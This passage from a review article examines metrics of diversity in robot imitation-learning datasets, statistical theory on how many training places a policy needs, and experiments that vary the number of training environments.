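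The plain signature also drops anything that stays constant, because it contains only changes. If someone repeats a movement at a counter five centimetres higher and nothing else differs, the signature is the same. That would be a serious omission in a measure of breadth. Versions of the kernel that first compare individual points can keep this information, and Sirigiri and colleagues use one for larger datasets.

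They then use the entropy to decide which demonstrations to keep. Their algorithm, FAKTUAL, needs no trained policy or robot trials. Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the demonstration that raises the entropy most. Once the set reaches a chosen share of its intended size, usually 50–90%, the algorithm fills the remaining places with demonstrations that increase the determinant most, which brings in more unusual ones.

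The simulated tests included three tasks from RoboMimic, a standard collection: moving a can between bins, fitting a square nut over a rod, and passing a hammer from one arm to another. Some of the data came from one skilled operator and some from six operators of mixed ability. Three more simulated tasks came from another collection, MetaWorld. In four other tasks, a real arm built from a kit opened a drawer, dragged a mug with a hook, put a marker in a holder and tidied objects away.

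On the RoboMimic tasks, subsets with higher entropy produced more successful policies, with correlations from 0.74 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. On three of the four real tasks, a subset chosen by FAKTUAL beat the full set of 50 or 100 demonstrations. Sirigiri and colleagues suggest that a good subset covers different situations evenly, and that adding the remaining recordings restores the original imbalance. The marker recordings, for example, contained more positions on the robot's left, and the algorithm roughly evened them out. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis, since they have no theory of why performance sometimes drops after the entropy levels off.

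### How much of the correlation is just the number of demonstrations?

Subset size probably explains most of the correlation between entropy and success. Both rise as a subset grows, and the correlations combine subsets of different sizes. On the nut task with skilled demonstrations, success with random selection rose from 25% with 30 demonstrations to 75% with 150. Any measure that grows with subset size would correlate strongly with that increase.

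A fairer comparison is between FAKTUAL and random selection for subsets of the same size. Sirigiri and colleagues publish enough results to compare 22 pairs of RoboMimic subsets this way, with each result averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Equal-sized comparisons | FAKTUAL ahead | FAKTUAL's average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 9 | 9 | 7.6 percentage points |
| Fitting a nut | 9 | 6 | 1.0 |
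| Passing a hammer | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |

On the can task, the choice of demonstrations clearly made some difference. On the other two tasks, the average advantage is too small to mean much, given how much the training runs varied. Random selection of 240 mixed-ability demonstrations of the can task gave results from 52% to 86%. On MetaWorld's door-opening task, FAKTUAL led by 9 points with 25 demonstrations but had no lead with 35.

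Choosing demonstrations for diversity sometimes lowered the success rate. With 60 skilled demonstrations of the nut task, the robot succeeded 47% of the time using FAKTUAL's selection and 55% using random selection. Sirigiri and colleagues think that difficult tasks need several similar examples of each movement before variety helps. On the hammer task, each demonstration added almost equally to the entropy, so the algorithm had little redundancy to remove.

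Even the can result provides little evidence about breadth, because each test stayed within one task and one setting. RoboMimic moves the objects around but keeps the same simulated workspace. The marker task came closest to testing transfer, since its tests included two positions absent from the recordings. No policy had to work in a new room. The study is useful evidence about which recordings to keep, but it leaves open whether signature entropy can measure how well a dataset prepares a robot for unfamiliar kitchens.

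### Simpler measures

Researchers can also skip the similarity table and measure how far the robot's movements vary. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded in Time*, did this for GiT, a dataset of two-armed tasks in which the robot must remember earlier events. They resampled every demonstration to 300 time points, calculated the variance between demonstrations at each point and took the average:

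$$D = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{t=1}^{300} \mathrm{Var}_i\big[q_i(t)\big]$$

where $q_i(t)$ is the joint position in demonstration $i$ at time point $t$. They report 0.50 for GiT and 0.28 for RoboMME, an earlier set of memory tasks. A separate figure for "complexity" measures how much the joints vary within each demonstration.

Variance is easy to compute and understand, but it depends more on extreme values than on coverage. If four demonstrations grasp a handle at heights of 0, 0, 10 and 10 cm, the variance is 25. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 10 cm, it falls to 14, although the robot has now practised at four heights instead of two. The comparison between GiT and RoboMME also involves different tasks and robots, since one dataset uses two arms and the other uses one. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the variance predicts success. Their results could hardly have shown whether it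 does, because the policies they tried averaged only about 2% on the simulated tasks, which depended heavily on memory.

High variance in movement can also arise because the demonstrators met plates in many positions, which improves coverage of states, or because they responded to the same plate in conflicting ways. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh drew attention to this distinction in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023). A metric that adds the two together may rise while the policy gets worse. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) reports this pattern for the shapes of movements. Success first rose with diversity and then fell, and larger datasets did better with more consistent demonstrations.

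For images, the usual measure is how widely the embeddings spread. *Open-AoE* (2026) presents a collection of phone videos of people's hands at work and compares it with three other collections using CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned pictures. To control for size, it draws 2,000 embeddings from each collection, repeats this 3,000 times and calculates six measures, including the order-1 and order-2 effective numbers of directions in which the embeddings vary. Open-AoE had the highest average on all six. The comparison didn't involve a robot, and the paper says that the benefit of using so many different phone cameras still needs controlled tests.

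A poor choice of similarity function can reduce a diversity metric to a count of demonstrations. In *Data Assessment for Embodied Intelligence*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2025) calculated a "diversity entropy" for 21 robot datasets. They took CLIP embeddings of the first, middle and last frames of each demonstration and compared them using a similarity function that falls quickly with distance. If the similarity between any two of $n$ demonstrations is zero, the entropy equals $\log n$, its maximum. In 18 of the 21 datasets, the published value is within 0.1 of $\log n$.

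The metric therefore ranks most of the datasets by their number of demonstrations. Xiao and colleagues give the lowest score, 3.912, to a dataset called Austin Buds and attribute it to limited variability. But 3.912 is the natural logarithm of 50, and the dataset has 50 demonstrations, so by this measure no two of them are alike. Friedman and Dieng warned that an overly sensitive similarity function makes every collection look diverse. The entropy does add information about a few datasets, such as a collection of door-opening recordings with 435 demonstrations but an effective number of only 194.

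None of these measures depends on where the robot will work, so a high score doesn't mean that a dataset is broad for a given job. Random noise, for example, can get a high Vendi score.

A measure of coverage compares the data with a reference collection instead. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining* (2025) takes 8,000 varied photographs from a public collection, OpenImages, and finds the most similar image in the robot or video dataset for each. The score is the average of these best matches:

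$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_i \, \mathrm{sim}(r_j, x_i)$$

where the $r_j$ are the $M$ reference photographs and the $x_i$ are images from the dataset. The paper's human videos scored higher than Open X-Embodiment, DROID and AgiBot World. OpenImages is an odd stand-in for a robot's future workplaces, but a company could replace it with photographs of the homes it plans to serve. The score would then be much closer to the definition of breadth, at least for what the camera sees.

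### Wallpaper and stiff drawers

Two kitchens with different wallpaper may have very different embeddings, although a robot can usually ignore the wallpaper. Two drawers may have almost identical embeddings even if one slides freely and the other sticks. A metric based on these embeddings would therefore increase with new wallpaper but barely change with a stiff drawer. Adding joint positions and motor commands may help, but GiT contains no force or touch measurements, so stiffness can appear there only through its effect on the movement.

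There is evidence for this worry. Sirigiri and colleagues recorded their drawer task under five kinds of lighting, and their method did not distinguish between them. That may be harmless, because recent policies cope well with changes in light. Their advice on wrist cameras is more troubling. They recommend leaving wrist images out of the calculation because these make all demonstrations look diverse, but *RoboLab* found that policies depended critically on the wrist camera's position. Replacing the signature kernel with another established similarity function for sequences also eliminated FAKTUAL's advantage over random selection.

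Researchers cannot tell from inspecting a similarity function whether it captures the differences that matter to a robot. To check a metric, they have to train policies and test them in new places, as they would to check a count of buildings. The metric was meant to avoid this expensive experiment.

Supporters of metrics can reply that the experiment only has to be done once. After that, anyone could use the metric to choose the next hundred homes for data collection without training a policy for each option, which could save a lot of time. Xiao and colleagues extracted features from 500 simulated demonstrations in about 74 seconds, whereas measuring a dataset's effect directly took 35,000 training steps on four high-end processors and then 50 trials of each task.

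They also provide some of the best evidence for this reply, though it comes from a separate "learnability" score, which combines the variety of a task's demonstrations with how easy they are to memorise. Across 60 task results in simulation, the score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the improvement from training, but this fell to about 0.3 within the groups whose tasks differed only in the object or its position. They then applied the score to two sets of 50 real demonstrations of picking up a red cube. The set with wider coverage scored slightly higher (0.165 against 0.158) and raised success by 26 points, compared with 18 for the other set. The comparison is fair because the sets were the same size, but with only two sets, the match between score and improvement could be luck.

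*DiscoDemo* (2026) gives a reason to prefer coverage. It compares seven ways of generating demonstrations automatically and trains a π0.5 policy on the output of each. On every task, coverage of the whole dataset correlated with success at least as closely as the Vendi score of movements from one fixed starting scene did. The paper acknowledges that the individual correlations are noisy because there are only seven datasets per task.

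A more direct precedent comes from language models. Sirigiri and colleagues cite work by Jung and colleagues (2025) in which a Vendi-style score called G-Vendi correlated strongly with language models' performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Robot metrics need this type of validation, but the result doesn't automatically carry over to robots, because they have to perform physical tasks.

The reply also depends on a metric working on new data with the same settings. Sirigiri and colleagues found that the best number of signature levels and the best balance between entropy and determinant varied with the dataset. If a metric has to be retuned against success rates for each new robot or task, it loses most of the work it would have saved. None of these studies includes a convincing test of whether the settings carry over. Such a test would involve fixing the settings in advance, scoring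 equally large datasets from different sets of homes, predicting which policy will do best in homes that none of the datasets includes, and then repeating the process with another robot.

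## What statistical theory says about learning from a limited number of places

A team that can afford 1,600 demonstrations could record 200 in each of eight homes or 50 in each of 32. Survey researchers have long faced a similar choice. Interviewing ten people in one street costs less than interviewing ten people in ten towns, but neighbours tend to be alike, so the interviews in one street provide less information.

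### What another demonstration in the same kitchen is worth

Suppose the team picks $M$ environments at random, records $K$ demonstrations in each, and wants to estimate the average of some quantity over all kitchens, such as how far the gripper has to travel. The value in demonstration $j$ of kitchen $i$ is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + u_i + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $u_i$ is the kitchen's own deviation from it, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to that demonstration. Let $\sigma^2$ be the total variance and $r$ the share of it that comes from differences between kitchens. This $r$ is also the correlation between two demonstrations in the same kitchen. When the team averages all its data, the kitchen part of the error shrinks with $M$ alone:

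$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{r\sigma^2}{M} + \frac{(1-r)\sigma^2}{MK} = \frac{\sigma^2}{MK}\,\big[1+(K-1)r\big]$$

With fully independent demonstrations, the variance would be $\sigma^2/MK$. The data is therefore worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{MK}{1+(K-1)r}$$

independent demonstrations, which is its effective sample size. The table shows the result for 1,600 demonstrations when $r$ is 0.3.

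| Places | Demonstrations in each | Effective sample size | Limit with unlimited recording in those places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 200 | 26 | 27 |
| 32 | 50 | 102 | 107 |
| 160 | 10 | 432 | 533 |

The team with eight homes has almost reached its limit of $M/r$ independent demonstrations. Another year of recording in the same homes would add less than one. Robot experiments have also found diminishing returns from repeated demonstrations in one place.

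This illustration is borrowed from survey sampling rather than fitted to robot data, and 0.3 is an assumption. A policy also has to learn which movement suits which situation, which is harder than estimating an average. Even within one dataset, $r$ depends on the feature. Counter height doesn't change between demonstrations in a kitchen, so $r$ is 1 and eight kitchens provide eight heights, however long the team records. If the plate's position varies as much within a kitchen as between kitchens, $r$ is close to 0 and all 1,600 demonstrations count as separate examples.

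The formula doesn't imply that a team should record only once in each home, because moving the robot costs time. If a move takes as long as recording $c$ demonstrations, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

$$K = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

With $c = 100$ and $r = 0.3$, the formula gives about 15 demonstrations per home. The policy may need more than this to learn a difficult movement at all, which the formula does not account for.

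### Guarantees for new tasks and new places

Theorists have proved related results for learning itself. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) analyses a learner that draws $M$ tasks at random from a population of related tasks, then $K$ examples of each. The learner uses these examples to narrow down the solutions it will consider later, for instance by choosing visual features that work for every task. If $M$ and $K$ are both large enough, the narrowed set will probably also suit new tasks from the same population. The required number of tasks does not depend on $K$, so extra examples can't make up for too few tasks. However, more tasks can reduce the number of examples needed for each, because examples from all the tasks help the learner find good features.

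Baxter's learner still gets some examples of the new task, so the theorem's setting is closer to collecting a few demonstrations in a customer's kitchen than to zero-shot use. The theorem also bounds only the average error over new tasks. If that average is at most 5%, up to one new task in ten could still have an error of 50%. The theorem's constants are too large for planning. Even in the simplest case, its guarantee of getting within 0.1 of the true error with 95% confidence needs about 130,000 tasks, though far fewer may be enough to get that close.

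Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, removed the labelled examples from the new task. They wanted a program to pick out one type of white blood cell in a new patient's sample, using samples that an expert had labelled for earlier patients. The program could look at the new patient's cells but received no labels for them. For a robot, this would be like looking around a new kitchen before starting work. With $M$ patients and $K$ cells from each, their bound on the gap between training error and error on new patients has the form

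$$\text{gap} \;\le\; A\left(\frac{\log M + \log(1/\delta)}{K}\right)^{\alpha/2} + \frac{B}{\sqrt{M}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and $A$ and $B$ depend on the method, with $B$ also depending on $\delta$. More cells per patient shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. Halving the second term takes four times as many patients.

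That bound assumes that the cells are independent draws from their patient, whereas successive moments in robot data are strongly correlated. A later paper, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021), proves a bound that allows any kind of dependence within a dataset but shrinks only as the number of datasets grows. When the error can range from 0 to 1, one of its terms is $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/2M}$, where $M$ is the number of datasets and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. With one dataset per home and 95% confidence, this term is 0.43 for 8 homes, 0.22 for 32 and 0.12 for 100. The bound also adds a term for the flexibility of the policy.

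Actual results can be much better than such bounds suggest. In the 2011 experiment, a classifier that Blanchard and colleagues trained on only ten patients misclassified 2.3% of cells in 25 new patients, compared with 1.3% in the training patients. Simply pooling the ten patients' data did almost as well. Ten patients were probably enough because each type of cell looks broadly similar in everyone. A robot trained in ten kitchens should not be expected to generalise as well unless kitchens are also that similar.

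Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, derived guarantees specifically for robots. The engineer starts with a spread of probability $P_0$ over candidate policies, tries the policies in $M$ training environments, and shifts the probability towards those that work, which gives a new spread $P$. With probability $1-\delta$,

$$C_{\text{new}}(P) \;\le\; C_{\text{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \log(2\sqrt{M}/\delta)}{2M}}$$

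where $C$ is the failure rate and the KL divergence measures how far $P$ has moved from $P_0$. The second term is a penalty for fitting the training environments too closely.

They tested this on a simulated vehicle that steered between cylinders using a depth sensor, with 50 candidate policies. A slightly tighter version of the formula guaranteed 82.2% success after 100 training environments and 90.4% after 10,000, both with 99% confidence. The vehicle's actual success rate, estimated from 100,000 further environments, stayed between 91% and 92% regardless of the number of training environments. The extra environments strengthened the guarantee but barely improved the policy, which is unsurprising with only 50 policies to choose from. In a separate test, the method guaranteed 88.6% success for a small drone after 1,000 simulated environments, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.

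A useful guarantee is much harder to get for a large neural network. With 100 environments and a KL divergence of 200, the penalty exceeds 1, so the formula gives no guarantee. The engineer also has to know how the policy performs in every training environment, either from simulation or from running the robot there, because a low error on recorded demonstrations is not enough.

### How many places rule out a misleading cue

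A policy can perform well on average while relying on a shortcut, and fail wherever that shortcut is misleading. Audits have found shortcuts in real robot datasets. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments are needed to rule out shortcuts, at least for one family of training methods. These methods look for features that have the same relation to the right answer in every training environment.

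Their model has some reliable cues and $d$ misleading ones, whose relation to the right answer changes from place to place. The learner has unlimited data from each of $M$ places. If the observations are a linear mixture of these cues, the method reliably ignores the misleading ones only when $M$ is greater than $d$.

The reason is a matter of counting equations. Let the vector $\mu_i$ list how strongly each misleading cue points to the right answer in place $i$. If the cues are equally noisy everywhere, a blend of them with weights $p$ looks equally trustworthy in every place when

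$$p\cdot\mu_i = \text{constant}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,M$$

This gives $M$ equations in $d$ unknowns, which generally have a solution when $M \le d$. The blend passes the method's test and lowers the training error, so the method tends to select it. With 20 misleading cues, such a blend would still exist with 20 kitchens, and a twenty-first kitchen would normally eliminate it. But a camera image of a kitchen could easily contain far more than 20 such cues.

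The result for non-linear mixtures is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the misleading cues on nearly all the training data but uses them in any environment that differs enough from the training ones, so it is almost always wrong where the cues are reversed. The only protection they identify is training in environments that roughly cover the range of possible ones, and in that case they expect ordinary training to work just as well.

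This proof shows that a bad solution can score the same as a good one on the training objective, but not that training would find the bad one. The model also concerns sorting examples into two classes, which is much simpler than controlling an arm. Still, the result is a good reason not to expect a better training objective to make up for a small number of kitchens.

### The chance that the next home contains something new

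Unseen mass is the total probability of everything that has not yet turned up in the data. It may seem impossible to estimate, but the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, does so by counting the types that have appeared exactly once:

$$\hat p_{\text{unseen}} = \frac{N_1}{M}$$

Suppose a team has recorded in 100 homes, and 12 of them each have a kind of drawer handle found in none of the others. The next home then has about a 12% chance of having a new kind. This is because, if we treat each recorded home in turn as the next one, 12 of the 100 have a kind missing from the other 99. The estimate could be several percentage points off, since it depends on just 12 handles, but it doesn't require guessing how many kinds of handle exist.

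Handles are only one feature. If ten independent features each have a 12% chance of being new, the chance that a home has at least one novelty is

$$1 - 0.88^{10} \approx 72\%$$

Real features aren't independent. A house with unusual handles may well have unusual taps too, because the same owner chose both. If the ten novelties always occurred together, the chance would still be 12%, so the real chance is probably between 12% and the figure for independent features.

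Novelty doesn't necessarily cause failure, since a policy may open an unfamiliar handle that works like a familiar one. The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts handles into kinds. If the team treats every handle as its own kind, the chance of a new kind is 100%. The written descriptions in HubEgo-100K are close to this extreme, with an estimated chance of about 80% that the next episode will have a new description. That figure reflects how annotators write more than how often a robot would fail.

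### Listing combinations, or recombining the parts

Even if a robot has seen every handle, tap and counter height in a kitchen before, it may not have seen them in that combination. Ten features with five variants each make $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, different kitchens. A hundred homes can include at most about 0.001% of them. If a policy worked only in combinations it had seen, no feasible amount of data collection would be enough.

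If the policy can learn about handles in one kitchen and counter heights in another, then use both in a third, its training data needs to include each variant only once. The table assumes that all variants are equally common and independent, and that the team chooses homes at random.

| What the policy must have seen | Number of items | Homes needed for about a 94% chance of seeing them all |
|---|---|---|
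| Every variant of every feature | 50 | 30 |
| Every pair of variants | 1,125 | 240 |
| Every complete combination | 9.8 million | about 180 million |

Five carefully chosen kitchens could in principle contain all 50 variants, but each handle would then appear with only one counter height and one kind of tap, so a robot could learn shortcuts that rely on those pairings. Training on every pair of variants makes such shortcuts less likely, and 240 homes is a realistic number for a well-funded company.

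Recombination also requires each feature to affect the task separately. A robot may have learned to pull a recessed grip from above on a low counter and to reach for a bar handle on a high one. Neither skill helps if its arm cannot get above a recessed grip on a high counter. Levine's argument that robots become compositional as they improve implies that such cases are uncommon. Researchers have tested recombination directly in simulation.

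### More contributors or more homes?

Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, base a whole model of robot generalisation on unseen mass. They divide a robot's expected success $G$ into two parts:

$$G = p_{\text{seen}}\,G_{\text{seen}} + p_{\text{unseen}}\,G_{\text{zs}}$$

where $G_{\text{seen}}$ is the success rate in situations that the training data covers and $G_{\text{zs}}$ is the zero-shot rate in all others. If $C$ contributors have independently drawn settings, and each reaches situation $s$ with probability $q(s)$, the expected unseen mass is

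$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{unseen}}] = \int P(s)\,\big(1-q(s)\big)^{C}\,ds$$

where $P(s)$ is how often the situation occurs in deployment. Rare situations disappear from this total very slowly. If one contributor in a hundred would encounter a situation, there is still a 37% chance that 100 contributors all miss it. If only one in a thousand would, the chance is 90%.

Felix and Yanase conclude that new contributors reach situations that existing collectors cannot, while existing collectors who keep recording mostly repeat what they have already covered. This is plausible for people who record only in their own kitchens. But the equation has no term for how much each contributor records, so it can't show that extra recording helps less. Felix and Yanase argue this point in words, although they describe it as proved in their abstract. The argument is weaker for collectors who travel. DROID's collectors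 kept moving to new places, and a paid team that visits randomly chosen homes might cover more than the same number of volunteers who record only in their own homes.

The model also doesn't imply that robots get better at unfamiliar situations. Suppose $G_{\text{seen}}$ is 90%, $G_{\text{zs}}$ is 30%, and new contributors reduce the unseen share from 60% to 40%. Overall success rises from 54% to 66% although $G_{\text{zs}}$ hasn't changed. The paper's central hypothesis is that $G_{\text{zs}}$ itself rises with the number of contributors, environments and objects. That would require the policy to extend what it learned to situations outside its data, and the equations don't cover how this happens.

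Felix and Yanase propose a sensible test but have not run it. They would hold the number of training samples fixed, vary the number of contributors, environments and objects, and measure success with objects, places and tasks left out of the training data. If all three numbers rose together, a positive result wouldn't show which of them had helped.

They also have a stake in the answer because their company, runibiLABS, is building Origami, an inexpensive robot whose owners would contribute data while developing their own applications. They acknowledge that contributors may cluster in certain regions, languages and settings. If nobody in some group of households would ever contribute, $q(s)$ is zero for situations found only in those households, and no number of contributors will reduce that part of the unseen mass. They also expect most contributions to begin in simulation. If a thousand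 developers work in the same simulated kitchen, their data may cover many ways to stack plates but only one kitchen.

### Are the training homes a random sample?

Nearly all these results assume that the training homes are a random sample of the homes where the robot will work. The effective sample size, the Good-Turing estimate, Baxter's bounds, the bounds of Blanchard and colleagues, and the basic guarantee of Majumdar and colleagues all make this assumption in some form. Rosenfeld and colleagues are the exception, because they seek a policy that works in any environment, including one unlike those used for training.

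In practice, teams often use convenience sampling, recording wherever access is easy, such as employees' homes, nearby rentals and the homes of people who answer an advertisement. In the earlier example, 30% of kitchens have knobs or recessed grips instead of bar handles. If a company records in 100 new flats near its office and all of them have bar handles, no handle type appears exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next kitchen has an unseen handle type is zero. That estimate is reasonable for another new flat near the office, but the true figure for the company's future customers is 30%.

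Weighting can correct a sample that has the wrong proportions. Suppose that 80 of the training homes are flats and 20 are houses, but 60% of customers live in houses. The company can give each house six times the weight of a flat during training. Using the standard survey formula for unequal weights $w_i$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

the 100 homes are then worth 50 equally weighted ones. Weighting can't help at all with recessed grips if none of the training homes has them.

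Majumdar and colleagues extended their guarantee to cases where the new environments differ from the training ones by a limited amount. In one simulated test, the obstacles in the new environments were larger by an average of 11 cm in radius. With 5,000 training environments, the guarantee was 93.0% if the obstacles stayed the same, and 80.3% if it had to cover any shift up to the chosen limit. They measured the shift by KL divergence, which is infinite if the new environments include anything that had no chance of appearing in training. The guarantee can therefore cover a city where knobs are more common, but not one with a kind of handle found in none of the homes the team could have chosen.

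Convenience sampling matters less if the first customers resemble the people who supplied the training homes. A company that records in its engineers' flats and sells only to other engineers may have a fairly representative sample, but it may not once the company sells to other people. Before collecting more robot data, the company could check this cheaply by asking a random sample of likely customers for photographs of their kitchens and counting how many show a type of handle, tap or counter that the training homes lack, such as knobs.

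## Experiments that vary the number of training places

Several teams have now measured what an extra training place is worth, some of them while holding the amount of data fixed.

### Early evidence

Gupta, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Robot Learning in Homes*, built mobile arms for under $3,000 each and collected 28,000 grasp attempts in several houses. In homes that had supplied no data, a model trained on these attempts did 43.7% better than one trained on laboratory data. The comparison can't isolate the effect of adding more houses, because the kind of place changed as well as the number.

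DROID (2024) came closer to a controlled test by comparing training data from its 20 most heavily recorded scenes with an equally large random sample of the whole dataset. The random sample's advantage appeared when the test conditions changed. But each policy also had demonstrations of the test task from the test location, so the experiment tested robustness to changes in a familiar place, not zero-shot transfer to a new one.

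In *Robot Utility Models*, Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024) did test zero-shot transfer. They trained separate policies for five short household tasks, such as opening drawers and picking up napkins, and reported an average success rate of 90% in new places with new objects. This figure includes retries, made when a general vision-language model classified an attempt as a failure. The result shows that policies for short tasks can work in unfamiliar rooms, but not how success depends on the number of training places.

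### Thirty-two places and a hand-held gripper

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how generalisation changes with the number of training places, using more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on a real robot arm. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper fitted with a camera, so they could move to a new place without transporting a robot.

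Most of the work concerned two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, tilts it over a mug and puts it down on a red coaster. The cap stayed on during the tests. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse, nudging it straight first if necessary, and places it on a mouse pad.

For each task, Lin and colleagues ran one experiment with 32 objects in one environment, another with one object in 32 environments, and a third with 32 "environment-object pairs", in which each environment had its own object. An "object" means everything the task needs, so a new object for the pouring task is a new bottle and a new mug. Collectors recorded 120 demonstrations for each object, environment or pair, and about 90% were usable.

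The team trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 training environments, using between 1/32 and all of the demonstrations. They left out combinations with too little data, which gave them 21 policies per experiment. To test generalisation to new environments, they moved the arm to eight places absent from the training data and ran each policy five times in each place.

Testers awarded up to three points for each step of the task and divided the total by the maximum. Suppose the robot grasps the bottle cleanly (3 points), tilts it so that only some of the water would reach the mug (2) and leaves it partly off the coaster (2). Its score is 7/9, or 0.78, although the trial counts as a failure under the paper's separate definition of success. An improvement can therefore raise the robot's score without raising its success rate, and a score of 0.78 doesn't mean the robot completes the task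 78% of the time.

To reduce bias, the testers placed the object in one position, ran all 21 policies in a random order without knowing which was which, and then moved the object to another position. Comparisons within an experiment are therefore unusually fair, but Lin and colleagues caution against comparing scores between experiments, because the places and starting positions may differ.

### What one doubling buys

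The scores rose with the number of training places, and Lin and colleagues fitted the remaining distance from a perfect score with a power law:

$$1 - S = \beta M^{-\alpha}$$

Here $S$ is the score, $M$ is the number of training environments, objects or pairs, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are constants estimated from the results. Each doubling of $M$ multiplies the gap by $2^{-\alpha}$.

| Task and what varied | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Share of the gap removed by a doubling |
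|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring, objects | 0.825 | 0.703 | 39% |
| Pouring, environments | 1.180 | 0.844 | 44% |
| Pouring, pairs | 1.068 | 0.579 | 33% |
| Mouse, objects | 0.826 | 0.697 | 38% |
| Mouse, environments | 0.827 | 0.466 | 28% |
| Mouse, pairs | 1.263 | 0.683 | 38% |

Suppose a policy scores 0.70 in new environments. According to these fits, doubling the number of training environments would raise its score to about 0.83 for pouring and 0.78 for the mouse task. The next doubling would add less, because it would remove the same share of a smaller gap between the score and a perfect score of 1. Halving that gap takes 2.3 times as many environments for pouring and 4.4 times as many for the mouse task.

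Blanchard and colleagues' theoretical bound contains a term that halves when the number of places quadruples. The mouse task improved at about that rate and pouring improved faster, but the bound applies to a different gap, the one between error on training data and error in new places.

Policies seemed to handle new objects better than new environments. Those trained with eight objects scored about 0.80 on new objects in both tasks, while those trained in eight environments scored 0.69 and 0.60 in new environments. These scores come from separate experiments, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

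### More places or more demonstrations

These fits don't separate the effect of more environments from the effect of more demonstrations, because the training sets with more environments also had more demonstrations. The table compares the team's smaller training sets at a fixed total of about 450 demonstrations.

| Environment-object pairs | Demonstrations in each | Pouring score | Mouse score |
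|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | about 56 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

On the mouse task, spreading the same amount of data over eight times as many pairs raised the score from 0.39 to 0.85. Using eight times as many demonstrations from the same 32 pairs then raised it only to 0.92. For pouring, more pairs added 0.18 and more demonstrations added 0.10, so extra demonstrations still helped noticeably.

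In these comparisons, every new place came with a new object. When the collectors used the same mouse and mouse pad everywhere, with about 420 demonstrations in total, the score was 0.60 with 4 environments and 0.65 with 32. Much of the improvement in the table's last column may therefore have come from training on more kinds of mouse. For pouring with one bottle and mug, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.80 as the number of environments went from 4 to 32, so the number of places did matter for that task.

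Scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, which meant about 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. In another experiment, with 16 environments and four objects in each, increasing the demonstrations from 800 to 6,400 slightly lowered the scores, from 0.78 to 0.73 for pouring and from 0.66 to 0.63 for the mouse task. The effective-sample formula from survey statistics suggests that there should be such a limit, but does not give its exact position.

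That experiment also tested whether collectors should use several objects in each environment. With only one environment, using four objects instead of one raised the pouring score from 0.14 to 0.36. With 16 environments, the extra objects made almost no difference to pouring and seemed to lower the mouse score, from 0.70 to 0.63. Lin and colleagues therefore advise visiting as many environments as possible and recording 50 demonstrations with one new object in each. They add that harder tasks may need more demonstrations.

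A policy trained with one object per place could in principle learn a shortcut, since a given mug always appears in front of the same wall. But the test places contained unfamiliar objects, so a policy that relied heavily on such pairings should have failed there.

Lin and colleagues tested their method on two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both in one afternoon. Policies trained on 32 pairs succeeded in 85% of trials for pouring, 92.5% for the mouse, 87.5% for the towel and 90% for the charger, all in new places with new objects.

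The robot did worse than these averages in some places. In one of the eight test places, it completed the pouring task in only two of five trials, and in each of two others it folded the towel in three of five. All four tasks used the same eight places, so the 160 trials provide much less information about unfamiliar rooms than their number suggests. Eight places are too few to estimate how often a robot would meet a room where it mostly fails.

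### How far to trust the power law

Each fit has only six data points. The correlations between the logarithms of the gap and of $M$ are strong, from 0.94 to 0.99 in absolute value, but any quantity that falls steadily will correlate strongly with one that rises steadily. A power law is a stricter condition, under which every doubling of $M$ removes the same share of the gap.

The mouse task with environment-object pairs doesn't follow this pattern well. Going from one pair to two removed about 2% of the gap, while going from 16 to 32 removed 62%. The fitted curve gives a gap of 1.26 for a single pair, which would mean a score below zero, but the measured score was 0.13.

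Lin and colleagues used that curve to forecast that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 environment-object pairs, and left testing this forecast to future work. The forecast depends heavily on individual results. Refitting the curve without the published score for 32 pairs gives about 9,800 pairs, and refitting it without the score for a single pair gives about 500. Training on more than 32 pairs would probably help, but the data aren't enough to predict how many are needed for near-perfect performance.

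The formula also has no error floor, a minimum gap below a perfect score that remains however many places the team visits. A policy might always lose a few points because the gripper slips or the camera cannot see behind the bottle. If these losses amount to 2% of the available points, no number of training environments will bring the score to 0.99. Lin and colleagues considered adding a floor but decided that six data points were too few to justify a third parameter. Omitting it is reasonable for describing their results but makes extrapolation riskier.

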